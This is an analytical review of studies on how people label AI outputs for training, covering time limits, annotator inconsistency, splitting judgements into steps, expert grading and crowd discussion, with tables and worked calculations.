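A time limit can improve some judgements. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016), Maddalena and colleagues asked crowd workers whether documents were relevant to a search topic. Limiting the time brought their answers closer to those of expert assessors, and a limit of 25 to 30 seconds per document gave the best results.

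Relevance is easy to judge quickly because a title and a few sentences often show what a document is about. A deadline may also stop people from losing focus or talking themselves out of a correct first impression. The result is a good reason to test time limits instead of assuming that longer is better, but it is weak evidence about whether 30 seconds, or three minutes, is enough to check a dose of blood-pressure medicine.

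Speed can also carry information about how strongly someone feels. Psychologists often model a choice as a build-up of noisy evidence that ends when it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. In the simplest version:

P(choosing the preferred option) = logistic(2av)

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

Here v is the strength of the preference, and a is the amount of evidence the person needs before deciding. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first formula has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with 2av in place of the difference between two scores.

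Suppose a is 2 and v is 1. The person will choose the preferred reply 98.2% of the time, and the average decision takes 1.9 units of time. If v doubles to 2, the percentage rises only to 99.97%, a change too small for a developer to detect from a few dozen answers. The average time falls to 1.0, which is much easier to notice. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this idea. In simulations based on real people's choices, adding response times made it possible to learn preferences from fewer questions.

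Measuring how long annotators take to decide could recover some of the information about strength of preference that a simple choice between A and B loses. A strict deadline would interfere with this, because it cuts short the slow decisions that indicate a close call. When someone needs four minutes to read two long replies, a difference of a few seconds in deciding is also hard to separate from differences in reading speed. The method therefore suits pictures or one-line answers much better than long advice.

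### Was there a preference to record?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether annotators have a preference at all, a question that comes before whether they have enough time to work it out. They draw on Philip Converse's (1964) study of public opinion, which found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question again after a long gap. These people seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because someone had asked.

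Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types. They applied these types to 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same prompt and reply differed by at least 15 points. The cases came from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots.

| Type | What the answer reflects | Suggested treatment | PRISM cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference, but the task demands an answer | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
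| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or a fault in the task | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Use it for training | 1 |

One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which Ghafouri and colleagues count as a non-attitude. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. They call this a constructed preference, because someone could reasonably see the answer as balanced at one moment and evasive at another.

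The team selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the table doesn't show that only one annotation in 44 is genuine. The labels also depend on the researchers' reading of the content rather than on reasons the annotators gave. Participants in PRISM often rated several models' replies side by side, so the same greeting might have received 100 next to bad replies and 10 next to better ones, which would be a good reason for the ratings to differ.

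The team also compared the ratings that the same person gave to very similar prompts, and counted ratings at least 15 points apart as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of pairs were inconsistent in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% in PluriHarms (240 of 673), a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how common inconsistency is. The reported average gap in PRISM was 23.7 points, but if 80% of the gaps were under 15, the rest would have to average at least 58 points. That seems unlikely, given that the 44 identical cases averaged 35. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in meaning, and the team expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful.

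The three pairs of PluriHarms prompts with equivalent meanings provide better evidence. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Three pairs are too few for a general estimate, but 100 people rated them, so the problem isn't confined to a few careless individuals.

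The less consistent half of annotators also gave lower harm ratings, by 13.2 points on average. When the team removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators can change the verdict even if nobody changes their rating. For example, if two of five annotators call a prompt harmful, the majority verdict is "not harmful", but if two of the other three are removed for being inconsistent, the verdict becomes "harmful" by two votes to one.

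Ghafouri and colleagues take the 18.6% as evidence that unstable answers bias the results. They may be right, but the change could have other causes. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale could produce part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes. A consistent annotator isn't necessarily a better judge of harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering or reweighting would improve a reward model.

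A developer who still wants to filter out inconsistent annotators will find it hard to do so in advance, because demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. Consistency tests also miss some problems, such as an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant practical.

### The same comparison three days later

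The most direct test is to show people the same comparison again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study of personalised answers, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons in total after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better (34 of 46) and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better (17 of 29).

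It makes sense for strong preferences to be more stable, but with so few comparisons, the difference between 73.9% and 58.6% could easily be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless used only the stronger preferences to train and test their model. The scale also had a middle option, "about the same", so some of the 24 changed answers may have moved to that option rather than to the opposite preference.

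A simple model can turn the 68% into an estimate of how reliable each answer is. Suppose each person has a fixed preference, and each recorded answer matches it with probability p, independently of the other answer. Two answers agree if both match the preference or neither does:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If a person's individual answers reflect their real preference 80% of the time (p = 0.8), agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which is consistent with the result. If we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the margin of error for p runs from about 0.69 to 0.88, but the true uncertainty is greater because only ten people took part.

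On this model, unstable answers could account for much of the disagreement between annotators. If p were 0.8 for everyone, two annotators with the same preference would agree 68% of the time, and two with opposite preferences would agree 32% of the time. Researchers sometimes find 65% agreement between annotators, which could occur even if their underlying preferences matched in 92% of cases. This is only an illustration, because the 80% comes from a different task. Still, before developers interpret disagreement as a difference in values, they should measure how often the same person gives a different answer when asked again.

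The fixed preference is an assumption, and a very different model fits the same result. Suppose people have a settled view on 36% of the comparisons and choose at random on the other 64%. Half of the random choices will match by luck, so agreement is again 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68. Asking the same person several times and taking the majority would reveal a real preference under the first model, because every answer contains some information about it. Under the second model, most answers contain no such information, and repeating those questions would only produce more random answers.

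Asking a third time wouldn't help tell the models apart, because both predict three identical answers 52% of the time. With four answers, the first model predicts an even split in 15% of comparisons and the second in 24%, so researchers would need many people to each answer the same question at least four times. Annotators would also remember their earlier choices, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

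The repeat test can't show whether time pressure caused this instability, because the researchers didn't vary how long people had. People may change their answers because they were rushed, because the two responses were about equally good, or because they noticed something new the second time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but they didn't compare people who had a deadline with people who didn't, either.

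A deadline could even make answers more stable. An annotator with no time to read might always pick the longer response, and would make the same choice three days later. That choice would pass a repeat test even though it didn't depend on the advice in either response.

Researchers could measure the effect of a deadline by randomly giving annotators either three minutes or unlimited time to compare the same pairs of answers. They could plant factual errors in some of the confident answers and have the annotators repeat the comparisons a few days later. If the deadline mainly made annotators less consistent with themselves, a developer could compensate by collecting more judgements. But if it mainly pushed them towards the confident answers with errors, collecting more judgements under the same deadline would only make the wrong result look more certain.

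## Where small steps improve judgement

Someone with three minutes to judge a long answer might judge better if given a smaller task, and there is good evidence that people do for some kinds of work.

### Adding up a receipt one line at a time

Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, had 110 people do the same work whole and in pieces. Each person did one of three jobs, in both versions:

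| Job | People | Whole version | Split version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 42 | Add up ten prices on a receipt | Add one price at a time to a running total |
| Sorting | 28 | Order seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each contains | Compare two lines at a time while software works out the order |
| Transcription | 40 | Type out 30 seconds of an audiobook | Type out five short clips, cut at natural pauses |

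People made fewer errors with the split version of every job. They got an estimated 10% of receipts wrong when the job was whole and about 5% when it was split. The estimate for arithmetic alone is imprecise, but the improvement across the three jobs was highly significant. Most people (77%) also preferred the split version.

Splitting made arithmetic and sorting slower. Adding up the whole receipt took about 55 seconds, and splitting it added 42 seconds according to the paper's text, or 19 according to its statistical table. People spent part of the extra time typing ten running totals instead of one total. Transcription took about as long either way, probably because people with the whole recording already paused it as they typed.

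In half of the trials, a small sum popped up eight times that people had to solve before continuing. These interruptions slowed people adding up a whole receipt but made little difference to those working line by line. Across all three jobs, there was only weak evidence that splitting the work reduced the effect of interruptions (p < 0.10), and interruptions had no clear effect on accuracy in either version.

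All three jobs have a right answer, and Cheng and colleagues chose them partly for their "clear correctness criteria". Their paper opens with a different example, ranking a large set of photographs by comparing two at a time. A person may prefer photograph A to B, B to C, and C to A, which can't happen with the odd numbers in the sorting job unless somebody miscounts. Quicksort, the method behind the sorting job, compares every item with one starting item. If it starts with B, it produces the order A, B, C without comparing A and C. If it starts with A, it produces C, A, B. Either result looks like a clear ranking, even though the person's preferences are circular.

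### One step of an argument

Judging a chatbot's answer is rarely as simple as adding up numbers. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought tried splitting up a harder task, evaluating arguments. It hoped that people who each checked one small piece could eventually assess expert arguments too long or difficult for any one of them.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, with subclaims and a few short quotations supporting each one. Another expert added opposing quotations. Each judge saw one step of the argument, such as a subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely that step was to be true. When the judgements were combined, a claim failed if any step failed.

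The analysis covered 49 of these argument trees and 2,722 judgements, including some from simpler versions for comparison:

| What judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims classified correctly. With the full arguments, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones.

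However, the researchers chose the settings for combining judgements after seeing the data. In the bottom row, a step passed only if roughly the lowest of the judges' estimates was above 23%. With the 25th percentile of the estimates and a cut-off of 50%, precision would have been 0.60 and accuracy 0.59. Choosing settings after seeing the data can inflate the results, as the top row shows. Those judges had no evidence and were guessing, but precision was perfect because the best settings accepted only two claims, both of which happened to be true.

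Requiring every step to pass also makes long arguments hard to accept. If judges independently pass each sound step 81% of the time, they will accept a sound four-step argument 43% of the time, close to the recall in the experiment. They would accept a sound 20-step argument only 1.5% of the time. To accept 90% of sound 20-step arguments, they would have to pass 99.5% of sound steps.

Better judges wouldn't fix every mistake. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations, from a review of the film, called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Taken alone, these make the claim fairly plausible. The rest of the review shows that the activists are immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but those clues were scattered, and a rebuttal could quote only 200 characters. A judge who thought the claim likely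 was reasoning well from the evidence on the screen. Ought describes such cases as ones where the claim is more than 60% likely given the quotation, but less than 10% likely given the whole text as well.

With the 25th percentile and the 50% cut-off, the procedure accepted nine false claims. By the researchers' count, ambiguous or figurative quotations like these contributed to three of them, and missing evidence to eight. In one case, the argument showed that a reviewer was glad a film was spreading despite a ban in China, but not that the reviewer was glad about its political message in particular. The rebutter could only quote from the review, and so could not use a quotation to show that evidence was missing.

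Some true claims failed because their evidence was spread across too many sentences. One review described a character's run of bad encounters in a way that made the film sound good, although no single sentence praised the film.

The experiment had no group of ordinary judges who read the whole review, which would have taken about four minutes. It therefore provides some evidence that judging steps is better than guessing, but no evidence that it is better than reading the whole review. The case for splitting depends on material that people can't realistically read in full.

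### Books that nobody has time to read

An annotator reading 250 words a minute would need nearly seven hours to read a 100,000-word novel before comparing two summaries of it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by cutting each book into sections. A model summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Annotators compared summaries of one section or one group at a time, looking only at the text the model had been given. The team estimated that each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if annotators had worked with whole books.

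Two people read each of 40 new books and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, as some human summaries did, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any intermediate stage, because mistakes accumulated from one stage to the next. The whole-book summaries often read like lists of events.

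One mistake came from a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. An annotator who saw only the same passage could easily have approved that answer. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build slowly, such as growing resentment, because each sign may be too small to mention in the summary of its section.

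The method is dated because current models can take in a whole novel at once, but annotators still have the same problem, since people read no faster than they did in 2021. A quick judgement with known gaps may well be worth having if the alternative is no human judgement at all.

### The first wrong step

Mathematics suits small steps much better. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports on a dataset of about 800,000 labels that OpenAI researchers collected on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions. Annotators knew the correct final answer. They marked the steps of each solution in order as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative one. To join the project, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on test questions.

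The team trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether solutions reached the right final answer, then used each to pick the best of many solutions to a problem. On recent science and mathematics exams, the model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the other. Because the two models had been trained on different sets of solutions, the researchers repeated the comparison with identical sets, using the large reward model in place of annotators. Training on steps again gave better results. An earlier study of primary-school mathematics had found little difference between the two methods, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to its smaller amount of step data.

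Labelling each step of a solution helps because it shows where a mistake is, whereas a wrong final answer shows only that there is one. Step labels can also reveal bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck.

The rule for combining step scores into a solution score hardly mattered. The team multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, but could also have used the lowest one. The two rules can rank solutions differently. Under multiplication, a solution with ten steps at 0.97 each scores 0.74, below a three-step solution at 0.95 each, which scores 0.86. The lowest-step rule puts the longer solution ahead, by 0.97 to 0.95. In practice, the team's four versions of the rule gave success rates between 77.4% and 78.2% on the main test problems. One would hope for such a small difference when everybody agrees that a solution is sound only if all of its steps are.

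Even here, good steps didn't always produce a good solution. Early in the project, annotators labelled several possible next steps at a time. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen step that they had marked as positive, or as neutral if none was positive. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made little progress. The team switched to having annotators check solutions the model had already finished.

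Developers can now get step labels without people. *LeanPRM* (2026) compares several ways to do this, including having a model continue from a step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. That count can mislead, because a model may recover from a bad step and still answer correctly. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatic step labels can still be less reliable than labels from people or AI judges.

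In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check solutions without using step labels. The model reasoned about a solution, labelled each step and gave an overall verdict, but the researchers rewarded it only when the verdict was right. After training on 3,200 solutions, its score for finding the first wrong step rose from 60.3 to 85.2. A model trained on the OpenAI project's human labels scored 56.5, but it was built on an older base model, so the gap doesn't prove that human labels are worse.

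Their explanation also identifies when judging steps should help:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is how much the model's written reasoning, Z, reveals about which steps are correct, Y, beyond R, the information the model had before it began to reason. The first term on the right, H(D | R), is how uncertain the overall verdict, D, was at that point. The formula subtracts an allowance for wrong verdicts, where Pₑ is the error rate, and H(D | Y, R), the uncertainty that would remain even if someone knew whether every step was correct. This last term is close to zero in mathematics. It is larger when an AI agent does a task such as booking a trip, because a poor step may do no harm and a series of sensible steps may still fail. The same model improved only from 43.7 to 49.1 on agent tasks.

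Human step labels may be least necessary where they work best, because when correct steps determine the outcome, a model can learn a lot about steps from outcomes alone. *VeriGate* (2026) adds a reason to keep checking outcomes: a model trained to judge steps gives more frequent feedback, but it can be biased, and another model can learn to exploit it.

Outside mathematics, it is often unclear what would make a step correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that developers usually have to estimate the value of an agent's action from the eventual outcome. In an audit of AI-generated labels for *PRO-Step* (2026), a system that searches for documents to answer questions, agreement measured by kappa was 0.82 on answers, 0.52 on searches and only 0.12 on reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up a tenth of the audit, so the last figure is rough. But labelling them meant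 judging whether a passage of thinking provided useful new information, and splitting the work into smaller pieces doesn't make that question less vague.

### Marking faults in a whole answer

Annotators can also read all the material and split only their judgement into parts. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers read a model's answer alongside its source passages and mark irrelevant phrases and unsupported facts. Workers judged completeness for the answer as a whole, because missing information has no location in the answer.

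Two workers agreed about irrelevance in 83% of phrases, about factual errors in 92% of sentences and about completeness in 85% of answers. Marking took about six minutes per question, the same as stating preferences, but that time covered only one answer, including a corrected version of it, while in the preference task workers compared every pair of four answers.

The team then trained one model on the marked faults and another on the preferences. The first made fewer factual errors. Workers also compared 200 pairs of answers. They preferred the first model's answer overall in 61 pairs (30.5%) and the second's in 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. That difference could easily be chance.

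Improving one quality could also make another worse. When the researchers removed the reward for relevance, the model copied large amounts of text from its sources, which made its answers very complete. Halving the weight on relevance, from 0.4 to 0.2, made answers almost 50% longer. The researchers, rather than the workers who had identified the faults, decided how much each fault mattered.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators read two long responses, highlighted what they liked and disliked, gave reasons and chose the better response. This took 455 seconds on average, only 9% longer than only choosing the better response. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the one before.

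In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary preferences. Under the standard Elo formula, a model with that lead wins about 73% of the time, though the confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points. This is better evidence than a higher score on the marked faults would be, because the final judges compared whole responses. Training on only the original and the fully rewritten version gave a rating of 1612, so the benefit came mostly from marking and rewriting rather than from breaking the rewrite into steps.

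Annotators hardly ever marked exactly the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't real disagreement, since annotators didn't have to mark every fault and might well have endorsed each other's marks. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask annotators whether they agreed with each other's marks.

### Three jobs an annotator might be doing

A different argument for splitting doesn't depend on accuracy. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers ask annotators to do three jobs without saying which. Annotators may be extending the developer's own judgement to new cases, providing evidence about something, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. The job affects whom a developer should hire and what disagreement means:

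| Job | Suitable annotators | What a 60–40 split suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | People who judge as the developer would | Some annotators misread the developer's wishes |
| Giving evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Some annotators are mistaken |
| Giving evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Opinion in the community is divided |
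| Exercising authority | A random, representative group | The group needs a fair way to settle the matter |

Coyne would therefore split annotation into dimensions and collect each one differently. Checking a medicine dose requires evidence about a fact, while judging whether it is offensive to repeat words from a popular song requires evidence about a community. The developer can decide whether a chatbot should sound excited, but a representative group should decide whether the chatbot takes a stance on a political controversy.

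This would prevent some mistakes, such as dismissing annotators for disagreeing with the developer when the aim is to learn what the public finds offensive.

The plan has a problem when the dimensions conflict. Suppose experts find a political answer accurate, a public panel wants the chatbot to stay neutral, and the developer likes the tone. Somebody has to decide how much each verdict counts. Coyne acknowledges this, but replies that any single reward already contains a weighting, and that developers can ask which of the three jobs the weighting belongs to. In an overall comparison, however, the annotators do at least some of the weighing. Once the dimensions are separate, a developer could give the panel's verdict a weight of 0.01, and its authority would have almost no effect. To prevent this, the panel would also need a say over the weights.

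When different people rate each dimension, nobody judges the whole answer, so the doctrinal paradox can also go unnoticed. People may not be able to judge the dimensions separately, either. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd workers reported more factual errors in answers that were merely off topic.

Coyne cites some evidence that rating each quality separately works better than giving an overall rating, but such results mostly concern splitting the question, not assigning its parts to different people. In the 2023 study, the same workers marked faults and gave overall preferences. The study did not test a system in which experts judge facts, a random sample judges politics and company staff judge style. The argument gives developers a good reason to separate questions that are judged by different standards, but not to split a question of fact or a matter of taste any further.

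### What the successful cases share

Small steps work best when people can check each step alone, the steps don't affect one another's value, and everyone knows how the results combine. The cases meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Case | Can people check a step alone? | Do the steps interact? | Is the recombination rule known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | Yes | No | Yes, addition |
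| Mathematical solutions | Yes, with the earlier steps in view | Only through those earlier steps | Yes, every step must be valid |
| Marked faults in answers | Mostly, with the whole answer in view | Yes, relevance competes with completeness | No, researchers set the weights |
| Arguments about film reviews | Often not | Yes, context changes what a quotation means | Partly, with cut-offs chosen afterwards |
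| Book summaries | Only partly | Yes, later events change what matters | No |

The mathematical case shows that the conditions can be a little looser than they sound. A line of algebra depends on the lines above it, but the annotator can see those lines, and no later line can make a valid one invalid. But in a novel or a review, a later sentence can change what an earlier one meant.

Small steps can help even when a task fails one of the conditions. Marking faults helped even though the faults interact, probably because annotators read whole responses and could judge each fault in context. The film-review judges and the book annotators did not have that context.

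Some parts of an answer can also meet the conditions while others don't. Suppose a reply to the credit-card question says that $20,000 of debt at 20% interest costs about $4,000 a year, so the person should keep the old car. An annotator who sees only the interest figure can check it in seconds. But the advice to keep the car depends on whether it still runs, what repairs would cost and how the person gets to work, and an annotator who sees only that advice doesn't have the information to check it.

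## Longer labelling by experts and by groups

A developer who wants a better judgement of the advice to keep the old car can hire someone who understands debt, show that person the whole conversation and pay for enough time to think it through. The developer can also have several annotators discuss the reply, so that one can point out what the others missed. Either way, each judgement costs many times as much as a short label, so the developer can afford far fewer of them.

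### Translators who mark every error

Translation again provides some of the best evidence that experts give different answers. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-examined the 2020 results of the annual WMT comparison for English into German and Chinese into English. They used ten translations of each text. People wrote three of the German translations and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest.

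Professional translators highlighted the errors in each segment with the whole document in view. A major error usually added 5 points to the score and a minor one added 1, so a segment with one serious mistranslation and two awkward phrases scored 7, and a segment with no errors scored 0. Six professionals worked on each language pair, and three of them judged each segment.

The original WMT scores came from quicker ratings on a 100-point scale. Researchers and translators rated the German translations, while crowd workers rated the English ones by comparing them with a human translation, so they didn't need to read Chinese. Freitag and colleagues also collected ratings on a scale of 0 to 6 from crowd workers and a separate group of professionals. The table shows how some of the translations ranked under each method.

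| Translation | Original WMT scores | Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| German, human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German, human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| German, Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| English, human A | Not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| English, human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| English, THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
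| English, DiDi (machine) | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Under the original scores, the human translation into English came last of the nine that WMT rated. The professionals who marked errors put both human translations clearly ahead, at 3.43 and 3.62 error points per segment against 5.03 for the best machine. Across all the systems, their ranking was negatively correlated with the original one. Most of the automatic scoring programs that Freitag and colleagues tested matched the professionals' ranking better than the original human scores did.

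Linguists reworded an existing German translation as much as they could. The original WMT raters ranked this paraphrase last, but professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easy to check. That may be true, but the WMT raters were researchers and translators, so a lack of training can't fully explain their ranking.

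### Changing one thing at a time

Unlike the original crowd workers, the professionals who marked errors in the English texts read the Chinese source. They were also more skilled and used a different scale, and more of them judged each segment. A developer who saw only those two rankings couldn't tell which of these changes was worth paying for.

The ratings from 0 to 6 come much closer to isolating the effect of skill, because crowd workers and professionals used the same scale and could scroll through the same documents. In the published scores, crowd workers rated human translations into German an average of 0.18 points above machine ones, while professionals rated them 1.11 points above. For translations into English, the gaps were 0.05 and 0.34. Each segment had one crowd rating and three professional ones, but extra ratings only make an average more precise and wouldn't make the gap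 six times as large.

Asking annotators to mark errors made much less difference to the rankings than hiring professionals did. Professionals ranked the systems the same way whether they marked errors or gave a single number, except that two neighbouring German systems swapped places and two English systems tied. The two methods agreed only moderately on individual segments (a rank correlation of about 0.5). A developer who wants to know which system is best could therefore probably save money by asking professionals for a single number, but would need the marked errors to find and fix particular mistakes.

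*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) also varied only the raters' skill. It used the Microsoft translations behind the 2018 claim of human parity, the same ones Läubli and colleagues used to test the effect of context. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers ranked the same translations in the same interface, with the neighbouring sentences in view. On a scale calculated from those rankings, the human translation scored 1.05 points higher than Microsoft's among professionals and 0.38 higher among researchers, and only the professionals' preference was statistically significant. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.254 between the professionals and 0.130 among the researchers. With only five raters, one unusual rater could account for much of the difference between the groups.

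Expertise doesn't always change which translation people prefer. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) compared translators with other fluent bilinguals on three language pairs from WMT 2019. Both groups preferred the human translation from English into Russian, by similar amounts, and neither had a significant preference from English into German. They disagreed sharply only from German into English. Both translators favoured one of the human translations over the machine's, while the non-translator chose the machine's 66% of the time and the human one 19%. But there was only one non-translator, so the disagreement could easily reflect that person's taste.

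None of these comparisons varied time alone, so they can't show how much of an expert's advantage comes from working more slowly.

### An hour for each comparison

Experts judging AI output now sometimes spend much longer on each judgment than a translator spends on a sentence. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of how well models do real office work, such as writing a legal brief or a financial forecast, in 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. People from the relevant occupation saw the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled results and explained their choices. Each comparison took over an hour, whereas the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically took about two minutes.

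Even with plenty of time and material, the professional graders agreed on which piece of work was better only 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Graders who picked winners at random would have agreed about half the time. The 71% is a little above the 65% that researchers sometimes find for ordinary comparisons of chatbot responses, but the tasks and the measure of agreement are different. GDPval had no group of crowd workers or hurried experts, so it can't show how much the hour improved the judgements.

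The written explanations may be more useful than the extra agreement, because a developer can't tell from a recorded click alone what to fix. When Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the explanations by theme, they found that Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting.

Grading this slowly is expensive. For each model, three people graded each of three attempts at 220 tasks, a total of 1,980 comparisons. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work. OpenAI therefore built an automated grader, which agreed with the human graders 66% of the time. It agreed with them less often on the work of OpenAI's own strongest models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers.

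*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, replaced the experts with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which judged the GDPval tasks using a rubric. As a check, the paper compared Gemini's verdicts with those of two other small models, and each pair of models agreed 72% to 77% of the time. The models agreed with each other at least as often as the human graders did, but this doesn't show how often a professional would have agreed with them.

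### Annotators who argue with each other

A cheaper way to improve on a quick label is to let ordinary annotators see each other's reasons. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) did this with three microtasks. Workers answered a question, and some also wrote down their reasoning. If a later worker gave the opposite answer, the software showed them that reasoning and let them change their answer, without the two workers ever meeting.

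Workers judged whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. This is harder than it sounds, because under the official guidelines a country's president counts as having lived there, but someone who merely works in a city doesn't. On ten difficult sentences, workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, compared with 71% for workers who also justified and reconsidered their answers. Part of the gain came before the second group read anyone else's argument, since 66% of their first answers were correct. Having to write a justification may have made them think harder, although Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out differences between the people in each group.

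They then compared the full system, MicroTalk, with independent voting at the same cost. MicroTalk reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a simple majority vote and 64% for votes weighted by each worker's estimated reliability. The 84% depended on keeping only workers who wrote relatively complex justifications. Without that filter, the system matched ordinary voting at a budget of $0.30 a question.

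The answers from ordinary voting stopped changing after three or four workers, and their accuracy never exceeded 65%, however many more workers the researchers added. Most people misread the same difficult sentences in the same way, so extra votes confirmed the mistake. A worker who understood the rule could correct the mistake only if the others saw their explanation.

Persuasion can also make answers worse. In an early version, almost as many workers dropped a right answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. Later, the researchers wrote some of the arguments themselves. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading these, compared with 20% after reading other workers' arguments, but the changes were no more likely to be in the right direction. Overall accuracy was higher with the researchers' arguments (80% against 71%), although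 that difference could be chance.

A live discussion partner can respond to a worker's particular mistake, unlike a written argument. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paired workers who disagreed and put them in a private chat. The guidelines gave each rule a short name that workers could cite, and either worker could end the discussion. On similar questions about where people had lived, live discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for reading one argument and reconsidering.

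In a word puzzle with up to ten possible answers, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%, though only 12 people took part. Written arguments would have been impractical because the writer would have had to rebut up to nine alternatives in each, whereas a partner in a chat needs to rebut only one.

Each chat took a worker 225 seconds on average, against 14 seconds for reconsidering alone, partly because workers had to wait for replies. Chatting therefore took about 16 times as long for roughly two and a half times the improvement. From the transcripts, the researchers attributed 79% of the changed answers about where people had lived to a convincing argument and 18% to learning something about the rules. Learning about the rules could also help workers with later questions.

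### Which disagreements discussion settles

MicroTalk and Cicero used questions with right answers, so in every disagreement somebody was wrong. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, added a more subjective task, judging whether product reviews were sarcastic. They put 316 crowd workers into groups of three, in which one person disagreed with the other two. The workers discussed each case by text in two rounds and then privately chose one of the labels or "irresolvable".

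Groups were less likely to agree when more of their members blamed the dispute on a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. It made no significant difference whether they were labelling sarcasm or where people had lived. This fits the idea that discussion settles mistakes and misunderstandings better than differences in taste. But the workers chose their explanations after the discussion, so they may have called the question subjective because they had just failed to persuade each other.

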